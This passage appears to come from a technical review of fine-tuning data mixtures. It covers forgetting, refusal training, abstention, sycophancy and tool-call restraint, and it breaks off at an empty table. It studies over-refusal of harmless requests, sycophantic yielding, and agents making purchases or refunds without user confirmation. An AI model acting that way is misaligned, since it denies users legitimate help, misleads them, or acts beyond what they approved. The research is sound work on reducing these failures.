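When the model did not write the replayed text, the KL penalty and ordinary training can have opposite effects on forgetting. Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and replayed either text the model had written or another model's pretraining data. With the KL penalty, replaying either kind of text almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests. Ordinary training on the other model's data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had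 to learn another new kind of text.

Shi and colleagues compared several sources of replay for chat models. In their own method, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once, and fine-tuning then keeps the model close to those answers. The table gives averages over three models and two domains.

| What the model rehearses | Change on IFEval | Average drop on five general tests |
|---|---|---|
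| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 |
| The new domain's answers, with a KL penalty | −43.3 | 20.6 |
| Its own text, written without a prompt, with a KL penalty | −14.2 | 9.2 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| Its own answers to them, ordinary training | −4.0 | 3.1 |
| Its own answers to them, with a KL penalty | −2.6 | 2.4 |

The models learned about the same number of new facts in every case. The choice of rehearsal text mattered more than the form of the loss. Rehearsing on text written without a prompt, which had worked so well for Marek and colleagues, left a third of the damage on IFEval. The two results are compatible, because Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in the Llama model only with knowledge tests. Unprompted text resembles web pages, so it gives a chat model little practice at answering requests. Rehearsing on instructions may have gaps too. The replayed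 prompts covered much the same kinds of task as the tests, and Shi and colleagues did not test abilities missing from those prompts.

These amounts of replay are far larger than 1%. Shi and colleagues gave the replay loss a quarter of the main loss's weight, equivalent to a 20% share, and tried no smaller weight except zero. At 16 times that weight, one model forgot slightly less but learned a quarter less. In one of their main comparisons, Marek and colleagues gave replay ten times the weight of the new text, equivalent to a 91% share. Neither result shows how little self-generated replay would be enough.

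### Training on the model's own answers

Another approach uses no replay and instead teaches the model the new task through answers in its own words. In self-distillation, a copy of the model with the correct answer in its prompt acts as the teacher. The student writes a response without seeing that answer, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on text it would write anyway, it should drift less than if it copied another writer's style. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports less forgetting with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning on answers saved from the teacher.

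Joshi and colleagues doubt that the source of the answers is what prevents forgetting. When they chose each method's settings by performance on old and new abilities together, ordinary fine-tuning matched self-distillation on chemistry and tool use. Self-distillation did better on the bar exam, gaining 26.7 points while losing 5.4 on old abilities, and it worked across a wider range of learning rates. But it could still cause serious forgetting when they chose its settings by performance on the new task alone.

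*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 versions of self-distillation on two models and five tasks, in 1,200 training runs. Most versions preserved more earlier ability than ordinary fine-tuning did for the same progress, but ordinary fine-tuning produced the most learning on the majority of tasks. On tasks that contradicted something the model already knew, such as arithmetic in base nine, models learned much more when the teacher wrote the practice answers than when the student did, with almost no additional forgetting. A student that still counts in base ten writes few answers from which it can learn the new rule.

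In Shi and colleagues' comparison, replay worked better than both methods that put the new task in the model's own words. Rewriting the new answers in the model's style reduced the average drop on general tests from 28.1 points to 11.5. Self-distillation reduced it to 14.2, but the models also learned only about half as many new facts. Replay reduced the drop to 2.4 without such a loss in learning. However, Shi and colleagues used one learning rate for all of these methods, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that tuning it separately for each method would narrow the gap.

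## Safety examples: refusals regained and harmless requests refused

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Mixing in examples of refusals protects against this, much as replay protects other abilities. The main difference is that too much replay mostly slows learning of the new task, while too many refusals can make a retailer's assistant refuse harmless requests, such as a customer asking how to kill a frozen app.

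### How harmless data weakens refusals

Each training step on the retailer's dialogues makes helpful openings such as "Sure, let me check" a little more likely. The dialogues contain no dangerous requests, so the training loss doesn't rise if the model becomes more likely to open its replies to those requests the same way. The first few words matter a great deal because a reply that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to help.

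Adding refusal examples penalises a model that has started to answer dangerous requests, because the model gives those refusals a low probability. Once the model reliably refuses such requests, more examples of the same kind have almost no loss and change little.

Researchers usually measure the damage to a model's safety by its attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe reply. Many of these "attacks" are plain requests with no trick in them. Researchers usually measure over-refusal by the percentage of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that the model refuses. These include words with two meanings ("shoot a photo") and harmless targets ("kill weeds in my garden"). Some researchers search the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", others ask a language model to judge them, and some also count partial refusals, so rates from different experiments are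 only roughly comparable.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven harmless tasks, from school maths to translation. Safety fell more at a high learning rate, which also tended to produce the best task scores, so developers have a reason to choose the riskier setting. At the high rate, the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B, averaged over three benchmarks, was 14% after training on translation and 31% after training on school maths. Mistral 7B, which gave unsafe replies to 65.5% of the prompts in one benchmark before any fine-tuning, became substantially less safe even at a low rate.

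They also tested which refusal examples help most. They took harmful requests from Aegis, a safety dataset, and separated those the model already refused from those it answered. They then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the requests the model had answered led to a lower attack success rate than training on the rest. One would expect this from the loss, since the model had little left to learn from the requests it already refused.

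### A few hundred examples among 20,000

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) reported an early measurement of how refusals vary with the number of safety examples. They started from models without safety training, so the examples taught refusals rather than preserving existing ones. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. Harmfulness began to fall at 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture) were enough to reduce it substantially.

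With 2,000 safety examples, 9.1% of the training mixture, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.09%, compared with 77.16% without safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

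Refusals also generalised only partly from questions to instructions. When the safety examples were questions ("How do I break into a house?"), the model complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than when the examples were instructions.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the chat models of that name, describes a similar experiment at a larger scale. As the developers added safety data, the most unsafe replies gradually disappeared and average helpfulness stayed fairly stable. False refusals became more common, but even with the full safety set they affected only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. They were far more common on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. At a rate of 0.05%, a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably find no false refusals, so over-refusal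 is easy to miss without a separate test of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

How much safety data a model needs also depends on its size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than models with 70 billion to be about as safe. Balancing safety against false refusals was also harder in the smaller models.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of fewer safety examples, again with 20,000 general instructions, using Llama 2 7B. They compared random safety examples with a chosen set that contained only refusals of harmful requests, drawn equally from each category of harm. The table shows attack success rates on one benchmark. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

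| Safety examples | Share of mixture | Random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The results roughly follow a saturating curve. The first 250 random examples lowered the rate by about 44 points, and the next 750 by only 7. Choosing the examples helped most at 100 and 150 examples. At 150, the chosen examples did about as well as 200 random ones would have. At 1,000, the two methods differed by less than a point, within the margin of error. Over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of examples for all the methods tested. Beyond a few hundred examples, adding more improves safety little and increases unnecessary refusals.

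Some of that over-refusal may come directly from the data. Pham and colleagues took their safety examples from the dataset Bianchi and colleagues released, and when they classified it they found some refusals of harmless requests. In one, the user asks for research on Kentucky's laws on store robbery, and the reply begins with "No" and warns against crime.

### Safety data that makes a model less safe

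Zhang and colleagues found that a poor safety dataset can be worse than none. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 in total, and averaged the attack success rate over seven tasks and three benchmarks.

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
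| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals only, balanced by category | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

At the same dose, random examples from Aegis cut Llama 3's attack success rate by more than half, while random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled it. Safety datasets contain some replies that comply as well as refusals. In one example that Zhang and colleagues ranked near the bottom, the question is about slipping an insect into someone's food, and the reply assumes that the person is a friend who enjoys eating bugs and would welcome it. A model trained on such replies learns to comply with requests that sound harmful.

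DataRx, their selection method, looks for examples that would correct the model's current behaviour. It first averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals of harmful requests, and again over 100 replies that comply. The refusal score of any request and reply is its similarity to the first average minus its similarity to the second. The method then ranks each safety example by

refusal score of the example's reply − refusal score of the model's own reply,

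so an example ranks highly if it contains a clear refusal of a request that the model would have answered.

The table shows the improvement in two steps. Keeping only BeaverTails refusals and balancing them by category removed most of the harm for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but both models were still less safe than with no safety data. Ranking the examples by what the model lacked then made both safer than with no safety data. When Zhang and colleagues chose the Aegis examples with the longest replies, Llama 3's attack success rate rose to 53.7%, perhaps because a refusal depends mainly on its first few words.

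Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety data during training on school maths. As the BeaverTails share rose, the models became less safe. With Aegis, a few examples lowered the attack success rate sharply, but in some cases adding more raised it again. They suggest that the models overfitted to the limited range of risks in those examples. Lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal, so a developer who adds safety data has to test the model on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

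### Diluting a fixed number of refusals

The experiments so far kept the amount of main data fixed. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* instead kept the number of safety examples at 4,000 and increased the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. As the general data grew, the models kept more of their general ability but gained less safety.

A companion comparison gives figures for 12,000 general examples. The attack success rates come from WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals (jailbreaks). MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test used in the replay experiments.

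| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Mistral 7B: attack success | Mistral 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 56.7% | 56.8% |
| 4,000 safety examples | 0.05% | 9.3% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 4,000 safety and 12,000 general | 15.3% | 63.4% | 29.4% | 55.5% |
| 4,000 safety examples, with LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 7.2% | 53.4% |

Over-refusal explains the low benchmark scores of models trained only on safety examples better than lost knowledge does. The researchers found that these models often refused harmless instructions, and a model that refuses to answer a history question gets no marks for it. Llama 3.1 also scored 63.4% when the training included general data, which would be hard to explain if safety training erased what it knew.

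The general data removed most of Llama 3.1's gain on WildJailbreak, but much less of its gain on SaladBench, another benchmark of disguised requests. The attack success rate on SaladBench was 24.6% before training, 0.02% after safety training alone and 3.2% after safety training with general data mixed in. Dilution seems to have weakened refusals most for the disguises that the safety examples covered least well, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

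LoRA, used in the last row, freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. It kept most of the safety gain with little loss on MMLU, without any general data. Bianchi and colleagues also trained with LoRA but found severe over-refusal at 2,000 examples. MMLU contains few questions that sound like dangerous requests, so a good score doesn't rule out over-refusal.

### An overcorrected model in Brazilian Portuguese

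*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) documents an overcorrection and its repair in a 1.7-billion-parameter model built for Brazilian Portuguese. After fine-tuning on about 291,000 general instructions, the model refused only 1–3% of harmful requests. The researchers then taught it to refuse in a separate round of training on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and general instructions.

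General instructions made up about 49% of an earlier mixture. For v2, the researchers increased the number of harmful prompts from 50 to 465 and wrote several refusals for most of them, for a total of 1,539 refusals. They kept the number of general instructions at 200, so the general share fell to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to half of the harmless test prompts. The table shows v2 and the two versions that followed.

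| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General instructions | General share | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| v3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 50.2% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| v4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

(For v3, Menezes and colleagues give a general share of 48.7%, but their own counts produce 50.2%.)

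Between v2 and v3, only the general instructions changed. The model trained on the same 1,539 refusals the same number of times, but in v3 it refused fewer than half as many harmless prompts. The number of refusals therefore can't explain the over-refusal on its own. Their share of the mixture fell from 82% to 45%, and training took longer because the mixture was larger.

The third version still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. For v4, the researchers nearly doubled the helpful answers, partly by repeating good answers to requests about crises. This halved the remaining over-refusals, although the difference was only four prompts.

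The researchers then ran a more controlled test, in which they kept the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the share of general instructions from 10% to 60%. A higher percentage therefore means a smaller share of refusals, which the table shows. The result for harmless prompts at 30% is calculated from a combined score that the researchers report.

| General share | General instructions | Refusal share | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
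|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 200 | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | about 780 | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | about 1,210 | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | about 1,820 | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | about 2,730 | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Menezes and colleagues report that over-refusal fell from 11 refusals to 2 as the general share increased to 50%, then rose. The fall is much better supported than the rise, which they warn could be noise. Their v4 model was trained on almost the same mixture as the 50% model, with about 120 fewer general instructions, yet it refused four harmless prompts instead of two. That difference is as large as the one between the 50% and 60% models. Each mixture also had only one training run.

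Changes in safety are even harder to judge, because with only 16 prompts, each one changes the refusal rate by more than six percentage points. The researchers retested v4 on larger sets, where it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 14.3%) of 184 harmless ones. When they read the six replies to harmful prompts that their program hadn't counted as refusals, they found only one real failure.

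### Harmless look-alikes as counterexamples

If every dangerous-sounding request in the training data is refused, the model can learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. A harmless request that sounds dangerous but gets a helpful answer is a counterexample to that rule.

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 refusals, and the request contains a violent word in 900 of them. Such a word also appears in 20 of its 10,000 ordinary dialogues ("your prices are killing me"), so 98% of the 920 training prompts with a violent word lead to a refusal. A model that relied on the word alone and reproduced these proportions would refuse 98% of the time when it saw one, even if the user wanted to kill a frozen app. Doubling the ordinary dialogues would add only about 20 more with a violent word and lower the figure to 96%. Adding 300 harmless requests with violent words instead would lower it to 74%, and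 adding 900 would lower it to about 49%. The word would then poorly predict a refusal, and the model could lower its loss considerably by taking account of what the user wants to do.

This also suggests why general data might correct only some over-refusal. When 82% of the examples in a mixture are refusals, a model may refuse even prompts that don't sound dangerous, because refusing is so common. General data can correct that, but it does less for harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, unless it contains similar prompts. The Manacá results are consistent with this, since requests about a friend in crisis remained a problem after the share of general data had recovered. But over-refusal fell for both ordinary and sensitive test prompts as that share rose, so the distinction isn't clean.

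Look-alikes, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, only teach a model what not to refuse. They correspond to the shortcut-only counterexamples of Jha and colleagues. The intended-only counterexamples are harmful requests in innocent language, such as a polite enquiry about another customer's address. Without them, a model may refuse only requests that sound dangerous.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that already followed instructions but had no safety training. They used 2,400 examples, which were all safety data, all look-alikes, or 1,200 of each. The figures are averages over several benchmarks.

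| Training data | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety examples | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 2,400 look-alikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| 1,200 of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half the safety examples with harmless look-alikes halved over-refusal and raised the rate of unsafe replies by about two percentage points. That would be a good trade-off for many assistants, though a developer whose model could help with weapons might not accept it.

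### How many look-alikes are enough

To choose their proportions, Li and colleagues first varied only the number of safety examples, from 600 to 1,800. Unsafe replies fell from 2.75% to 0.7%, with most of the improvement by 1,000 examples. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. The experiment didn't test fewer than 600 examples, so it can't show whether most of the over-refusal already appears with a few hundred.

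They then kept 1,200 safety examples and added look-alikes:

| Look-alikes added | Unsafe replies | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 800 | 1.45% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
| 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,400 | 1.20% | 1.8% |

Adding one look-alike for every two safety examples cut over-refusal by two thirds, and adding one for every safety example cut it by nearly nine tenths. Adding more brought no further improvement. The test had 500 harmless prompts, so the last two rows differ by only two refusals.

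These results are probably too optimistic for other kinds of prompt. The researchers made the test prompts the same way as the look-alikes in training, so a model that had learned an exception only for prompts of that kind would also pass. The model trained on their final dataset refused harmless prompts from other sources far more often, rejecting 34.8% of those from XSTest and 51.9% of those from a harder set called EvoRefuse. The final training run also used a higher learning rate and different safety examples, so the source of the test prompts may not explain the whole gap.

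A comparison with WildJailbreak's training set, which also includes look-alikes, shows more clearly how much the type of look-alike matters. Li and colleagues trained the same two models on both datasets with the same settings. The construction of FalseReject, a set of harmless but difficult prompts, inspired their method for making their own look-alikes.

| Model and training data | XSTest prompts refused | FalseReject prompts refused |
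|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2,400 examples from Li and colleagues | 34.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak | 6.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 2,400 examples from Li and colleagues | 18.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak | 6.0% | 56.3% |

In both models, WildJailbreak worked well on XSTest and badly on FalseReject, while the smaller set did the opposite. WildJailbreak has more than 100 times as many examples, but it still didn't teach the models to answer the prompts in FalseReject. A developer who used only one of these tests would choose the dataset that did badly on the other.

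*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a similarly local effect in models trained to refuse certain political requests. Training on pairs of similar requests, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer, lowered over-refusal near the boundary by 48 percentage points in a Qwen model and 53 in an R1 model. Correct refusals fell by only about 3 and 4 points. The models learned the distinction in the pairs very well, but their XSTest results barely changed, so they did not learn to treat dangerous-sounding requests more carefully in general.

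Developers of larger models also use look-alikes. Meta included a higher proportion of borderline examples in Llama 3's safety data, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that they were important for keeping false refusals low.

### The wording of the refusals

The replies in the safety examples can matter as much as the requests. Most refusals are a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by an explanation. The stock sentence is the same whether the request is about bombs or forged banknotes, so a model can learn to produce it from any rough sign of danger. But the model has to use the details of the request to predict an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal.

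Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by rewriting the replies, but not the requests, in 256 safety examples and mixing them with 1,024 general ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last two columns come from two sets of harmful prompts.

| Reply in the safety examples | XSTest harmless prompts answered | AdvBench prompts answered | MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
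|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock sentence from the refusals raised the share of harmless prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71%, even with no look-alikes in the training data. An explanation that named the requested action raised the share further. The model also answered slightly more of the harmful prompts in one or both sets. On four tests that included jailbreaks, however, the model trained on explanations alone was about as safe as the one trained on full refusals.

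Kim and Kim found the same trend with larger safety datasets. A limit of a few hundred refusals that suits one dataset may therefore be too low or too high for another whose refusals are worded differently.

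## Overcorrection when models learn to abstain, disagree or leave tools unused

Training a model to abstain, disagree or leave tools unused can overcorrect it, much as training it to refuse can. A retailer's assistant that invents delivery dates needs examples of saying "I don't know", but it may then say this about returns policy questions it can answer correctly. If it agrees with any customer who insists, it needs examples of standing by a correct answer, but it may then contradict customers who are right. An assistant that searches the order database when someone asks about the weather needs examples of answering without tools, but these could also stop it looking up orders.

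Researchers have varied the share of corrective data when training models to abstain and to leave tools unused. For disagreement, the later measurements of overcorrection compare different kinds of training data rather than different shares of corrective data.

### Saying "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced refusal-aware tuning, which teaches a model to abstain from answering questions beyond its knowledge. In its simplest form, the developer asks the model every question in a training set, keeps the answers the model got right, replaces the others with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. *KARL* (2026) points out that the examples have to be rebuilt for each model because models know different things.

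Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured overcorrection using mixtures in which the target answer was "I don't know" in 80% of the examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU (a multiple-choice test). The model abstained on most of the remaining questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong |
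|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 33.2% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Original, told that it may say "I don't know" | 53.9% | 20.8% | 50.0% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary answers only | 55.0% | 38.1% | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 63.9% | 21.6% |
| Refusal-aware tuning on filtered examples | 43.5% | 10.9% | 53.3% | 9.6% |

On TriviaQA, refusal-aware tuning cut wrong answers by 20 points and right answers by 21. About half of the drop in right answers also appeared after fine-tuning on ordinary answers, so abstention doesn't explain all of it. On MMLU, the same share of "I don't know" examples cut wrong answers by 11.5 points and right answers by only 2.9. The researchers trained all the parameters for TriviaQA but only a small set of added parameters for MMLU, so the difference may come from the training method as well as the questions.

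Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for over-abstention. One is that very similar questions get opposite labels, such as when a model knows the year of one album but not of another. The other is that training changes what the model knows. After a short round of training on 1,000 questions it already answered well, Llama 3 improved on 69% of the MMLU questions it had been likely to get wrong. In refusal-aware tuning, those questions would still have the label "I don't know".

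Their remedy drops questions on which the model is improving, then keeps the known questions it answers most consistently and the unknown ones it answers least consistently. The last row of the table shows the result. The remedy did better than the simple method on their combined score, which weighs the loss of right answers against the loss of wrong ones, but the model gave fewer right answers than with the simple method in both tests.

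### Doses of unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 maths problems, replacing 0, 1, 10, 30 or 50% of them with corrective examples. These were problems that another model had altered so the answer was impossible to determine, for example by removing a necessary fact. Training on solvable problems alone made models abstain less. One model's abstention rate on word problems with no answer fell from 30% to 8%. The figures below are approximate averages over several tests.

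| Model | Abstains when it should: 0–1% dose | 10% | 30% | 50% | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Below 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 55% at a dose of 0, 45% at 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | 50–53% at every dose |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25% | 75% | – | 98% | 36% at a dose of 0, 25% at 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% | 49% at doses of 1–30%, 43% at 50% |

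There seems to be a threshold between 1% and 10% for the three larger models and between 10% and 30% for the smallest. At 10%, accuracy fell by no more than 5 points on most sets of solvable problems, but by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

The rewards suggest why both the gain and the harm depend on the share. A correct solution to a solvable problem earned 1, as did "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and everything else earned 0. Suppose the model thinks a problem is unanswerable with probability *u*, and would solve it with probability *c* if it were solvable. Attempting it earns (1 − *u*)*c* on average, and abstaining earns *u*, so abstaining pays when

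*u* / (1 − *u*) > *c*.

For a hard problem with *c* = 0.3, the best choice depends on the dose. At 1%, the odds that the problem is unanswerable start at 1 to 99, and abstaining is the better choice only if a clue multiplies those odds by 30. At 10%, a clue that multiplies them by 2.7 is enough. At 30%, the odds start at 3 to 7, so abstaining is better even without a clue. At 50%, a model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would do best to abstain from every problem it wasn't certain to solve.

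Three features of the experiment make the harm hard to interpret. The unanswerable problems replaced solvable ones, so some of the lost accuracy may come from less practice at solving problems. The researchers also checked a sample of the altered problems by hand and found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable. Training on those may teach a model to abstain on problems that can be answered. Finally, the solvable test questions were almost all maths, so over-abstention in other subjects would have gone unnoticed. Abstention did spread well beyond maths, rising from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

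A second dose experiment found a more gradual trade-off between correct answers and abstentions. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to match a face, a voice or a description to one of several stored profiles and answer a question about that person. A question is unanswerable if the person isn't among the profiles. Before training, the model answered 34.0% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 39.6% of the unanswerable ones. After reinforcement learning with no unanswerable questions, these figures were 43.0% and 0.6%. After training with equal numbers of both kinds, they were 24.3% and 63.0%. When 38% to 44% of the training questions were unanswerable (0.6 to 0.8 for each answerable one), the rate of correct answers stayed near its original level.

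With a fixed share of unanswerable questions, the amount of abstention can still vary widely depending on the rewards. Oh and colleagues kept the ratio at 0.6 unanswerable questions for each answerable one and halved both the reward for abstaining correctly and the penalty for abstaining wrongly. Correct abstention fell from 28.8% to 8.4%.

### Whether models withhold the right answers

A model that abstains often may still be poor at choosing when to do so. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to abstain, using questions that come with retrieved documents. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the training had raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Before this training, the model got 43.2% of the answerable questions it later declined right, compared with 49.1% of all answerable questions,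 so the declined questions had been only slightly harder for it than average. The training methods were built for other tasks, and models trained with them may choose better there.

Training a model to abstain also works less well for some kinds of error. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), the training sets contained 1,000 refusals and 1,000 ordinary correct answers. When the refusals covered errors that draw on real associations with the subject, such as giving the city where someone worked as their birthplace, the model refused only 33% of similar test questions. The internal states behind such errors vary from subject to subject, which leaves the model little common pattern to learn.

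### Holding firm against the user

A sycophantic model adopts the user's view even when that view is wrong. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that models would agree with a false sum if the user did, though they otherwise recognised it as false. Their corrective examples added user opinions to public language tasks and trained the model to ignore those opinions when answering.

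*Room to Reconsider* (2026) observes that most tests of flattery count only the correct answers that a model abandons. Such tests miss overcorrection, so Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both yielding and updating in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Yielding is how often a model drops a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one and asks if it is sure. Updating is how often it corrects a wrong answer after receiving a note with relevant evidence.

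They used preference training to teach models to resist pressure, either with examples of resisting pressure alone or with added examples of accepting evidence. The table shows the changes in Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Less yielding to pressure and more updating on evidence are better.

| Test | Resisting only: yielding | Resisting only: updating | Both kinds: yielding | Both kinds: updating |
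|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematical reasoning) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only on examples of resistance severely reduced the model's updating on evidence when it checked claims, but did not reduce it at all when it recalled obscure facts. Adding examples of accepting evidence removed this loss in both tests where it had occurred, though in mathematical reasoning the model then yielded more than before training. Results were mixed for the other models too. Qwen3 8B yielded little before training, but training it to resist made it yield more in all four tests. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive yielding and updating, which may be why training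 changes them together.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports the same pattern. Training models only to resist persuasion destroyed their ability to accept correct arguments, training them only to accept it weakened their resistance, and training them to do both gave the best overall accuracy. The problem can appear even when the user presents no evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and the user then tentatively suggested the right answer. It concludes that training models only to be sceptical can lead them to reject true information.

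### Leaving tools unused

Many models can call tools, which are programs for tasks such as looking up an order, sending an email or doing a calculation. The developer lists the available tools, and the model has to choose one or recognise that none fits. When no tool fitted, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time and open models up to 37.5%, according to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026).

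Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, made corrective examples from 7,500 requests in a set of 60,000 tool calls. They removed the right tool from the list available for each request and changed the answer to an empty list. For example, a model asked for 1 + 2 when it has only a multiplication tool should call nothing. To choose the proportion of these examples, they fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 examples and varied the share with empty answers. As the share rose, the model got better at leaving irrelevant tools alone but worse at making the calls it should. Overall performance peaked at a share of about 10%, which they expect to vary with the model and the dataset.

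There may be no proportion of corrective examples that teaches a very small model both to leave irrelevant tools alone and to make necessary calls. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a 500-million-parameter model that left irrelevant tools alone only 15.3% of the time. Longer dialogues, some of which evidently taught it to hold back, raised this to 90.7% when they made up 21% of the training data, but its accuracy on simple necessary calls fell from 22.7% to 0.7%. The developers now force the model to make a call whenever it has tools. In *When2Call* (2025), supervised training on examples of when not to call also made a 4-billion-parameter model too cautious, and its score on one test of necessary calls dropped by 6.2%. Preference training reduced that loss, and an 8-billion-parameter model improved on every test.

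The content of the examples can matter more than their share. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B partly on public data in which some replies used stock phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". About 16% of the examples in the mixture began without a tool call. They then filtered out the stock refusals, which lowered that share to 7.3%, and tried adding two kinds of example in which the model rightly declines. In one, the necessary tool was missing. In the other, a near miss, the model had a tool on the right topic that couldn't do the job, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. The final column counts purchases, cancellations and refunds made without the user's confirmation in 547 shopping tasks.

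| Training | Necessary calls not made (of 400) | Unsuitable tools left alone (of 240) | Unconfirmed actions |
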